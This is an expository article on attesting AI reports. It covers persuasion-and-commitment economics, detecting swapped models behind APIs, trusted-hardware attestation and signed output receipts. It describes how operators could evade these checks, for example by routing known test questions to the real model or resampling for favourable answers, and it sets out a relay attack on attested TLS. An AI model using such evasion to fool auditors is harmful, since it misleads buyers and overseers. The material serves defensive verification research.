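# Hardware and cryptographic attestation of AI reports, and how far it amounts to commitment

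## Background: information structures, commitment and signed evidence

Attestation of an AI report is proof, attached to the report, of which model and which settings produced it. The proof usually takes one of two forms. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that can sign a statement about the software running inside it. Or the operator can attach a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that a fixed model gave this output on this input. This kind of proof keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. Both forms are meant to let someone act on a report without taking the sender's word for where it came from. Economists have studied persuasion and disclosure by interested parties for decades, and their models offer a way to work out what such a proof is worth.

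Suppose a buyer asks the AI assistant on a water pump seller's website whether a particular pump is any good, and gets a favourable report with a signed statement attached. According to the statement, the report came from a certified model, meaning one that an outside auditor has examined and approved. The buyer's software confirms that the signature is valid.

If the signature works as intended, the buyer knows that the text came from the approved model and that nobody has altered it since. This rules out an employee typing the praise by hand, but it falls well short of showing that the pump is good. The signature would be just as valid if the company had picked the documents that the model read about the pump, or had asked the question thirty times and passed on the most flattering answer. How much the report should change the buyer's opinion of the pump depends on how often the company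 would have sent the same words about a bad one.

### Senders, receivers and information structures

The economic models have two players, a sender who controls the report and a receiver who acts on it. In the pump case, the sender is the company rather than the AI model, since the company profits from the sale and decides how to run the model. The receiver is the buyer, though a purchasing program could fill the same role. The state is the fact the receiver wants to know, which here is whether the pump's quality is high or low. Both players start with the same estimate of the probability that it is high, called the prior, and the receiver updates this estimate by Bayes's rule after reading the report.

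An information structure is a rule that gives the probability of each possible report in each state. A laboratory that passes every good pump and one in ten bad pumps has an information structure, whether or not anyone has written it down. So does a seller's AI assistant once the seller has fixed its pipeline, which is everything that turns a request into a report: model weights, code, settings, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), retrieved documents, filters and random seed. Other names for an information structure in the literature include "signal", "signaling scheme" and "experiment".

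Most later work starts from the model in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The sender picks an information structure before learning the state, and the receiver sees which one the sender picked. Chance then determines the state, and the information structure sets the probability of each report in that state. The receiver reads the report, updates and acts. A rational receiver cannot be wrong on average, so the receiver's estimates after the various reports, weighted by how often each report arrives, must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes's rule imposes no other limit. Every distribution of estimates with that average can be produced by some information structure, so the sender can look for the one that benefits it most.

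### One product under three sets of rules

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) gives a simple example. A product's quality is high or low with equal probability. A buyer who adopts it earns 1 if quality is high and loses 3 if quality is low, while a buyer who walks away earns 0. If the buyer puts the chance of high quality at p, adoption is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, so the buyer adopts only when p is at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 if the buyer adopts and 0 otherwise, whatever the quality. With no information, p stays at 1/2 and adoption is worth −1 to the buyer, so there is no sale.

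Suppose first that the seller can only talk. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing, nobody can check it and it does not bind the sender. This seller wants the sale in either state, so it always sends whichever message gives the best chance of adoption. Every message it uses must therefore be equally profitable, as *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows for any sender whose preferences do not depend on the state. If the chance of adoption were above zero after one message, it would be above zero after all of them, and the buyer's estimate would have to be at least 3/4 every time. But the estimates must average 1/2, so the chance of adoption is zero and the buyer is right to ignore the seller.

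The zero depends on the seller having only one product to push. Lipnowski and Ravid find that a seller with several products, and no preference about which one sells, can credibly name the best because it gains nothing by naming another. An AI shopping assistant whose operator earns the same on every sale could therefore be of some use without attestation.

Hard evidence is a message that the seller can withhold but cannot forge. For example, the seller might know the quality and hold a laboratory certificate that proves it. A seller with a high-quality product shows the certificate. A buyer who sees no certificate concludes that the quality is low, provided the buyer is sure that the seller had one to show. The buyer then adopts exactly when quality is high, which happens with probability 1/2. This is also the full-disclosure payoff, which the seller would get if it had to reveal the quality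 every time.

Commitment is the sender's inability to depart from an announced information structure after learning the facts. With that power the seller can do better than honesty. Let it announce the following rule: the report is always "good" when quality is high, and it is "good" one time in three when quality is low. Otherwise the report is "bad". The chance of a "good" report is

P(good) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

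and Bayes's rule gives the buyer's estimate on reading one:

P(high | good) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ 2/3 = 3/4.

That is just enough to adopt. A "bad" report proves that quality is low, so the estimate drops to 0. The average estimate is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, as it must be. The product sells two times in three, although it is good only half the time.

No other rule does better. The buyer adopts only when its estimate is at least 3/4, and its estimates must average 1/2. If it adopts with probability a, those cases contribute at least 3/4 × a to the average, so a cannot exceed 2/3. (At exactly 3/4 the buyer is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it adopts. A seller unwilling to rely on that could send slightly fewer false "good" reports and lose almost nothing.) This 2/3 is the seller's commitment payoff, the most a sender can expect when fully committed to an information structure of its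 choice.

| What the seller can do | Chance of adoption | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk: send any message | 0 | 0 |
| Hard evidence: show or withhold proof of quality | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Commitment: fix a reporting rule in advance | 2/3 | 0 |

The last column shows that the buyer gains nothing on average under the seller's best rule, because it gains 1 in each of three adoptions out of four and loses 3 in the fourth. Commitment makes the report believable, but a seller that chooses its own rule keeps the whole benefit, so a buyer would much prefer the plain proof of quality.

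In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. As in the product example, she is certain when she acquits and indifferent when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, with or without evidence, gives a sender more than commitment does, so 2/3 is the most the pump company can achieve with any attestation technology.

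### Why the seller needs commitment to reach 2/3

The best rule requires the seller to send "bad" for two in every three low-quality products, but once the seller knows that quality is low, it would rather send "good". *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) states the assumption that the sender cannot swap the message for a more favourable one after the state is settled. Without that restriction, every report would be "good", the buyer's estimate would stay at 1/2, and the seller would lose the sale.

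Hard evidence about quality does not let the seller do as well as commitment would. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that a sender with only verifiable messages can reach a commitment outcome only if that outcome is deterministic, with one fixed action in each state. The seller's best rule has the buyer adopting a low-quality product one time in three, so verifiable messages alone cannot achieve it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) proves a related theorem for cheap talk. Outside knife-edge cases, commitment is valuable if and only if the committed sender would want to randomise. A committed sender who is not allowed to randomise can still gain over cheap talk. The prosecutor would then choose a fully revealing investigation and win 30 percent of cases, compared with none under cheap talk.

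Randomness is therefore a large part of what commitment has to protect. An AI pipeline can easily produce randomness, since a language model's output is normally sampled partly at random, but it is much harder to stop the seller from sampling again after an unwelcome result.

Commitment can also be partial, as in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022). In that model, the sender announces a rule, but the report follows it only with some probability, called credibility. Otherwise the sender learns the state and picks the message freely, and the receiver cannot tell which happened. Credibility ranges from 0, which is cheap talk, to 1, which is full commitment.

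In this model, the seller in the product example sends "good" whenever it is not bound by its announced rule, but it can compensate by announcing a stricter rule. At credibility 0.8, a rule that calls low-quality products "good" one time in six keeps the overall rate of false praise at one in three (0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 = 1/3), and adoption stays at 2/3. At credibility 2/3, the announced rule has to be perfectly accurate. Below that, no rule is strict enough, and adoption falls to 0. So an attestation scheme that the seller could get round one time in five would serve it as well as a perfect one, while a scheme it could get round two times in five would be useless to it. The cut-off of 2/3 is particular to this example, but Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion, a small loss of credibility causes a sudden drop at some prior and some level of credibility.

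The receiver is sometimes better off when the sender is less credible. In the paper's main example, a government commissions a report on the economy to attract a firm's investment. When credibility falls from 1 to 2/3, the government has to commission a more informative report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

### Hashes, signatures, nonces and cryptographic commitments

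Attestation relies on a few standard tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. Anyone who has the hash of an approved model can therefore test whether another file is that model, without needing a copy of the approved model for comparison.

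A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. It shows who the signer was only if the person checking has a reason to connect the public key with a particular chip or company, and for that they have to trust whoever vouches for the key.

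A nonce is a random number used only once. The buyer sends a new one with each request, and the signed statement has to contain it, so the seller cannot reuse a statement it collected last month. The nonce proves that the statement is fresh, but not that the seller produced only one statement.

A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. In a common version, the owner hashes the data together with a random string and publishes the hash. Outsiders learn nothing useful about the data from the hash. When the owner later reveals the data and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that neither has changed.

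Cryptographic commitment is easily confused with commitment in the economic sense, which concerns conduct. A company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its system prompt today and run a different prompt tomorrow. The published value prevents the company from lying later about which prompt it had fixed, but does not force it to use that prompt or to pass on what the model wrote. A cryptographic commitment helps with economic commitment only when some further mechanism ties the conduct to the fixed data.

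A minimal signed statement for the pump report would contain a hash of the approved software and model, the buyer's nonce, a hash of the report's text, and a signature over all three from a key inside the chip.

Signed evidence depends on the assumption that nobody can sign without the private key. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that much of public-key cryptography rests on mathematical problems that experts have good reason to believe would take too much computation to solve, although how hard they are remains an open question. For some schemes, the assumption that signatures can't be forged became less safe in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

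The companies did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from a US National Security Agency notice of that week that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst is less sure, because the agency had already recommended larger curves and long RSA keys (an older type) beforehand. The companies say that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, the US signature standard that Valsorda wants everyone to adopt. Newer designs can still be weak, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though the attack affects no system in use.

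A valid signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the signature scheme behind it. Replacing a weak scheme is also slow. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when the verifier rejects all vulnerable keys, so adding strong keys alongside weak ones adds little security.

### What full commitment requires

Attestation differs from commitment even when signatures are perfect. Arieli and Stewart divide the commitment assumption into three elements: the receiver knows which information structure the sender chose, the sender discloses every result, and the sender cannot fake results.

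Attestation most directly prevents faking. If the certified model's report was "bad", the company cannot write "good" and pass it off as the model's work. An attested report therefore resembles hard evidence, which the company can withhold but cannot forge. However, it is hard evidence only of what the model wrote, not of the pump's quality, so the buyer cannot count on the 1/2 in the table.

Knowing the information structure requires more than identifying the model that produced the report. *Information Bargaining* (2025) sets out the steps of commitment: the sender chooses a rule, commits to it in front of the receiver, and then sends the report that the rule produces. A receiver who does not know the rule cannot apply Bayes's rule to the report. The 3/4 in the product example was calculated from two probabilities, the chance of "good" when quality is high and the chance when it is low.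 A hash of the model contains neither probability and identifies only one component of the pipeline. Even a buyer who knew every component would still need someone to measure how often the pipeline reports "good" for bad pumps.

Full disclosure fails if the company can run the pipeline privately and withhold the results it dislikes, even if it has promised one public test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to a first experiment and can then run more in private. Drug companies do this when they run further trials after approval and hold back bad findings.

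Legal and professional institutions often supply the commitment that a signature alone does not. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include the legal duty of American prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and the rule at major medical journals that researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Registration makes the trial's design public and lets others notice if the results are never published, while a signature on a finished report does neither.

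Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the requirements are not independent. If the sender may conceal its result but can send only verifiable messages, and the receiver knows which experiment took place, the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. A buyer who knows that the seller ran a particular test, but hears nothing about the result, can assume the worst, so concealment gains the seller nothing. How far attestation amounts to commitment therefore depends heavily on whether it can show the buyer which pipeline ran and how many times, as well as who wrote the report.

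## Detecting a swapped model without attestation

Without attestation, the buyer has only the operator's word for which model wrote the report on the pump, and an operator can have several reasons to run a different one. The most obvious is cost. A smaller model from the same family needs less memory and computing time, as does a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits at some loss of precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that an operator may also divert requests to another version when the right one is overloaded, without meaning to deceive anyone. A seller with an interest in the answer has a further motive. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, note that an operator could train a model a little further to build in a bias, or add a hidden system prompt that serves its commercial goals. Such changes could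 make the pump reports consistently favourable, rather than just worse, as a cheaper model would.

Sometimes the operator does not know that anything is wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the company's servers from choosing the most likely next words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

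### The audit of shadow APIs

The best evidence of how often models differ from their labels comes from one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable, without documenting where their answers come from. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model.) The team found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

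The team then tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three popular services. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent), the best match was not the advertised model. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

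A failed check is good evidence that an endpoint differs from the official service, but weaker evidence of which model the operator is running. The two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, much closer than such a small model should get. In two other failures, the fingerprint pointed to a larger and more expensive sibling of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not save the operator money. The failure rate among these three services, chosen partly for their popularity, also can't be generalized to the whole market.

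The largest performance gap occurred where the fingerprint matched. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82 percent right through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three shadow services, a gap of up to 47.21 points. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If they are right, the label was accurate but the answers were still far worse, so a user who knows the correct model name still knows little about how the rest of the pipeline behaves. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a method for auditing reasoning effort.

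### Tests that use only the text

Cai and colleagues tested the main detection methods on open models, with quantised copies as the substitutes. One method trains a classifier to recognise a model by its writing style. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues' classifiers distinguished four models from their 8-bit copies with accuracies between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, which is no better than chance. Asking the model what it is does not help either, because the models gave their family and developer but no reliable information about size or compression, and one line in the system prompt was usually enough to make them give a false name.

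Model equality testing is a more formal approach. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service (x) and from a trusted copy of the model (y), and computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). The result is large when answers agree more within each set than across the two. To see how large a value chance alone would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recomputes it.

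For smaller models, this test detected a quantised copy less than 20 percent of the time. It did better on larger models until Cai and colleagues mixed the answers so that the quantised copy wrote only one in five. The test then raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for an honest operator.

Benchmark scores are even less sensitive to a swapped model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit copy 77.8 percent. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original. An operator can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

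Newer text-only tests are cheap and very good at catching a complete swap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They ask each of five such questions 50 times and compare the answer frequencies with those in stored answers from a trusted service. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, and an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to single-token answers.

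The 16 models in the trial by Miao and colleagues were all distinct products, so the results do not show whether the test would detect a compressed copy of a model. An endpoint serving the real model could also fail the test if its settings had changed. An operator that recognises the test's unusual questions can route them to the real model.

### Log-probabilities and ordinary noise

Some services return log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor with a copy of the model can compute log-probabilities for the same text and compare the two sets. Even small changes to the weights shift these values, and Cai and colleagues rate this comparison the strongest software method. But several large providers did not release log-probabilities when the team checked in March 2025, and an operator that does release them can stop at any time.

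Even an honest operator's log-probabilities will not match the auditor's exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

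Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times and always choosing the most likely token, produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues, also using the most likely token each time, put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the models, and the outputs never matched exactly. An auditor therefore has to allow a margin for variation that occurs even without a swap, and a lightly compressed model's outputs can fall within that margin.

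### Checks that re-run the model

Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token, give an auditor more to compare. In TOPLOC, the operator takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer for every 32 new tokens, because rounding errors affect large values least. The operator then encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full set. An auditor who has the weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass, up to 100 times faster than generating it, and checks whether the activations match within set tolerances.

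TOPLOC had no false alarms and no misses in Ong and colleagues' own experiments. It caught wrong models, 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit, and hidden prompts, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. But the margin was small for 8-bit arithmetic, and Karvonen and colleagues consider TOPLOC's single fixed threshold too coarse to catch quantisation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) argues that checking only the last layer gives poor protection against an operator that approximates some of the model's other layers, and has auditors recompute selected blocks of layers instead.

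A more basic gap is that matching activations show only that the approved model processed the text, not that it wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such methods as "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". An employee could type the praise of the pump by hand, pass it through the approved model once and attach a valid record.

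Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the operator chose each token. Many servers add random noise to the score of every candidate token and pick the highest total. If the operator and the checker share the seed that generates the noise, the checker can repeat the draw and see which token should have won. When the operator reports token t and the checker's draw gives token u, the discrepancy is

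(score of u + T × noise of u) − (score of t + T × noise of t)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The discrepancy is zero if the tokens agree, as more than 98 percent did in the team's tests. It is small when rounding has tipped a close call, and usually large when the text came from somewhere else.

With 300 tokens, this check separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues also offer an activation check that needs only two tokens to catch a 4-bit copy, but, like TOPLOC, it cannot show who wrote the text.

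### Verification through private inference

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, consider a different case, where the user already sends prompts in a form the operator can compute on but not read. The user hides three extra "sentinel" tokens at random places in the prompt and arranges the input so that the sentinels and the real prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party computes in advance the scores the named model gives after those sentinels. If the returned scores match, the operator must have run the named model at least on the sentinels, without being able to tell which tokens they were.

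The scores distinguish a model from even slightly altered versions of it. Noise in honest runs changed them by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471 and 8-bit compression by at least 3,499.

An operator can still skip part of the work and hope to miss the sentinels. If it drops half the tokens at random, all three sentinels survive about one time in eight. A second version of the protocol therefore mixes a secret pattern, one of 100, into every token of the real prompt, and a small program on the user's side recovers the pattern from the output. The program is about 99 percent accurate, but if errors at different positions were independent, an honest operator would pass at all 128 positions of a short prompt only 28 percent of the time (0.99 to the power 128), so the user would have to allow some mismatches.

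Verification adds little overhead to private computation, which is itself very slow. The second version took 22 seconds to produce one token from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and about 38 minutes for 100 tokens. That is roughly 15 times faster than zkLLM, a system for zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Cai and colleagues measured 117 tokens a second from a model of similar size on an ordinary server. The speed also depends on splitting the work between two parties, and privacy fails if they collude.

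### Who can check, and what a pass is worth

| Method | What the checker needs | Usable by outsiders on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | Answers from a trusted copy or the official service | Yes |
| Benchmarks | Reliable published scores | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | The weights, and log-probabilities from the operator | No |
| Activation checks | The weights, and activation records from the operator | No |
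| Token check with a shared seed | The weights, the seed and the operator's sampling method | No |
| Private inference | Sentinel scores from a trusted party that has the weights | Not as published, since the design assumes public weights |

If the pump seller uses a closed model, the buyer can use only the two weakest methods. The model's developer could run the others, or give the weights to an auditor, but the buyer would then have to take the developer's or auditor's word. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method is reliable against a determined operator, and they favour trusted hardware.

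A passed test can still shift a buyer's beliefs a good deal. In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew the true models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest endpoints and missed 5 percent of swaps. A buyer who starts out 90 percent sure that a service is honest should, after a pass, be

(0.9 × 0.97) ÷ (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.4 percent

sure, and after a failure only 22 percent sure. These figures describe the endpoint while the auditor was testing it. They apply to the report on the pump only if the operator handled the buyer's question in the same way as the auditor's.

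Guan (2026), in *AEX*, calls fingerprinting and equality tests "inferential" for this reason, in contrast to a signature that ties one request to one response. Re-running the model gives more specific evidence, but still not about a single report. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for their token check, and a pass at that size is evidence about the batch as a whole, so another model could still have written one pump report of a few hundred tokens within it.

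## How trusted hardware signs an AI output

Unlike these tests, trusted hardware can produce evidence about a single connection or a single report, in the form of a signature.

The protected area, or TEE, for a large AI model is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a cloud server typically runs several under a control program called a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change anything inside the virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and restricts the hypervisor's access, so the operator can switch the machine off but is not supposed to be able to read its contents or alter a running program. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Remote attestation is how a distant party checks what such a machine is running.

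### From start-up to a checked connection

Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes each step for the system that runs AI features on private WhatsApp messages. Suppose the pump seller's assistant ran on a system built the same way.

The server first loads the virtual machine into memory. A security processor inside the AMD chip then hashes the loaded pages, which hold the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up files, to produce a hash called the measurement. An operator that changes the software cannot make the chip report the old measurement.

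Much of the software loads later, so each layer checks the next. The start-up files contain the expected hash of the main file system. That file system contains a program, the attestation agent, that checks everything loaded afterwards.

An attacker could exploit anything outside this chain. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found two such gaps, described in its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The machine read some configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement, so a Meta insider could have used them to load malicious code while the attestation remained valid. A malicious hypervisor could also have supplied false tables of the available hardware, giving fake devices access to protected memory. Meta fixed both gaps.

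The model's weights load after the chip has taken its measurement, so the chip relies on software it has already measured to check them. Before the weights load, this software, which runs inside the virtual machine, compares their hash with one that Meta has registered in a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company. The buyer still needs a reason to accept the registered hash as the right one, and that reason depends on who examined and approved the model.

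Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory and need their own attestation. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. As it starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, and it later signs a report on its own state. The virtual machine compares this report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted channel. Meta describes one-way authentication, in which the virtual machine checks the GPU. The buyer relies on this check indirectly, because the approved software would not have finished starting up if the GPU had failed it.

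When the buyer's device opens a connection, it sends a nonce. The attestation agent creates a new pair of keys for the connection and asks the chip for a signed report. In simplified form, the chip produces

Sign_chip(M, V, H(K), H(B))

where M is the measurement, V is the firmware versions and security settings, K is the new public key and H is a hash function. B is a bundle that contains the nonce and Cloudflare's signed log entries for the weights, prompts and application. The chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into it and from the firmware versions, so outdated firmware results in a different key.

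The buyer's software then checks that:

1. AMD's root key, which is built into the software, leads through a chain of certificates to the key that signed the report.
2. The measurement and the hashes of the later components are in the log, and nobody has revoked them.
3. The firmware is recent enough and the security settings are correct.
4. The bundle contains the nonce that the buyer has just sent.
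5. K is the key in use at the other end of the connection.

Trail of Bits found that an early version got two of these checks wrong. It accepted the version number the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's certificate, so old, vulnerable firmware could have passed as new. The report also contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and then impersonated it indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

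The customer can also leave part of the checking to someone else. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for the company's encrypted service. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence, with help from NVIDIA for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The token is more convenient, but the customer has to trust Intel's service as well as its chips.

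### Signing the machine and signing the output

The connection report shows that a machine runs approved software. The chip signs it before the buyer asks about the pump, so it contains neither the question nor the answer.

This may be enough for a buyer connected directly to that machine. Only the approved software should have the private key that matches K, so text that arrives over the encrypted connection should have come from that software. But the buyer cannot prove this to anyone else, because both ends of an encrypted connection share the keys that protect the messages, so the buyer could have made up the transcript.

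The evidence is also of little use if the seller queries the model and forwards the answer, because the seller could attach a valid connection report from that morning to any text.

Something inside the TEE has to sign an output to show that it came from the machine. Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a simple way to do this. When the service starts, it creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the attestation includes the matching public key. The chip attests to the key once, and the software then uses it to sign every result. In an older format that Phala still supports, the signed text is just the hash of the request, a colon and the hash of the response.

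Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a fuller record. This is one vendor's draft and not an adopted standard. Its main contents are

Sign_TEE(H(request), H(response), H(model), H(A), M, time, nonce)

where A is the chip's attestation document, M is a set of measurements and the nonce is optional. The record also includes details such as the model's name and the running time, and typically takes up less than a kilobyte. Anyone who has the request and response can recompute their hashes.

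Besides checking the signature, the verifier has to obtain A, check it against the chip vendor's root key and confirm that it contains the signing key. Without that link, a receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", in the words of *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes zero-knowledge proofs instead. The signatures in Guan's AEX scheme have this limit and do not show which weights the provider used.

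Even with a key from inside the TEE, the signature covers whatever the program hashes. Tsyrulnikov points out that the two hashes do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. A badly designed program could sign any text the seller gave it, and its receipts would still be valid. The buyer therefore depends on someone having read the approved program and confirmed that it signs only the model's output.

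Designs differ in how much of the pipeline they sign. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the system prompt:

Sign_TEE(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y))

Here π is the system prompt, y is the output, and σ_in and σ_M are earlier signatures over the inputs and the model. A change to any of the four invalidates the signature. In AIR, by contrast, the request hash covers whatever the program treats as the request, which might be only the user's question.

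The checker also needs the exact bytes of the response. When a response is streamed in pieces, Phala hashes the complete stream, including the formatting codes between the pieces. A buyer who sees only the text displayed on the seller's website cannot recompute that hash. Phala also notes that ordinary web clients do not verify the receipts, so the buyer needs special software.

Phala's current receipts come from a gateway, a program that passes requests on to the machine running the model. The gateway's TEE can show that the gateway handled the exchange, but the gateway's statement about the model's machine needs separate evidence. Phala includes a reference to that evidence and says coverage varies by provider.

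Many of these signatures may need replacing soon. AIR allows only Ed25519 signatures, and Meta's connection keys use the Prime256v1 curve. Both rely on elliptic curves of about 256 bits, the size Valsorda suspects is no longer safe.

### How evidence is tied to a connection, and the relay finding

Most secure web connections use TLS, a protocol that begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds the chip's evidence, which must show that the approved machine is at the other end of this connection. Meta does this by putting the hash of the new public key in the signed report. Cohere puts an encryption key in the report's data field, and the customer's software encrypts each request so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

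*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a number from the handshake itself. The server picks a secret number y and sends Y = g^y, which both sides need in order to work out their shared keys. The evidence contains

b = H(server role, group, Y)

where the group is the mathematical setting for the calculation. The client computes b from the Y that it received and compares the two values, so evidence for another connection fails the check. The application itself needs no changes.

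In July 2026, press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) drew attention to a weakness in attested TLS that vulnerability databases had listed since March. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the TLS handshake. All seven allowed a relay attack, in which the client accepts genuine evidence from an approved machine while its connection ends at another one.

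The weakness arises because the evidence is sent during the handshake, before both sides have finished deriving the keys that will protect their messages. In slides for a standards meeting that month, Sardar (2026) described the core problem as binding evidence to a server that the client has not yet authenticated.

Sardar and colleagues list Meta's WhatsApp system, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and two software packages from Privasys among the affected products. They also list a test implementation adopted by a working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. They recommend sending the evidence after the handshake instead, as Privasys began doing in September. Trail of Bits likewise recommends attesting a value derived from the record of the handshake.

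In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Meta's October revision still sends the evidence in the handshake certificate, tied to the client's nonce and the new public key, which is one of the seven combinations that failed.

How serious this is depends on how an attacker could obtain the approved machine's temporary private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak designs, which tie the evidence only to a nonce, from robust ones, which include data such as the server's certificate. Under its assumptions, an attacker would need physical access to extract the secrets that defeat a robust design. Sardar and colleagues argue that keys can also be exposed without physical access, for example through poor random numbers. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but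 do not show that it exposed the keys of any attested service. The disagreement may matter little to the pump buyer, since a seller that owns its servers has physical access anyway.

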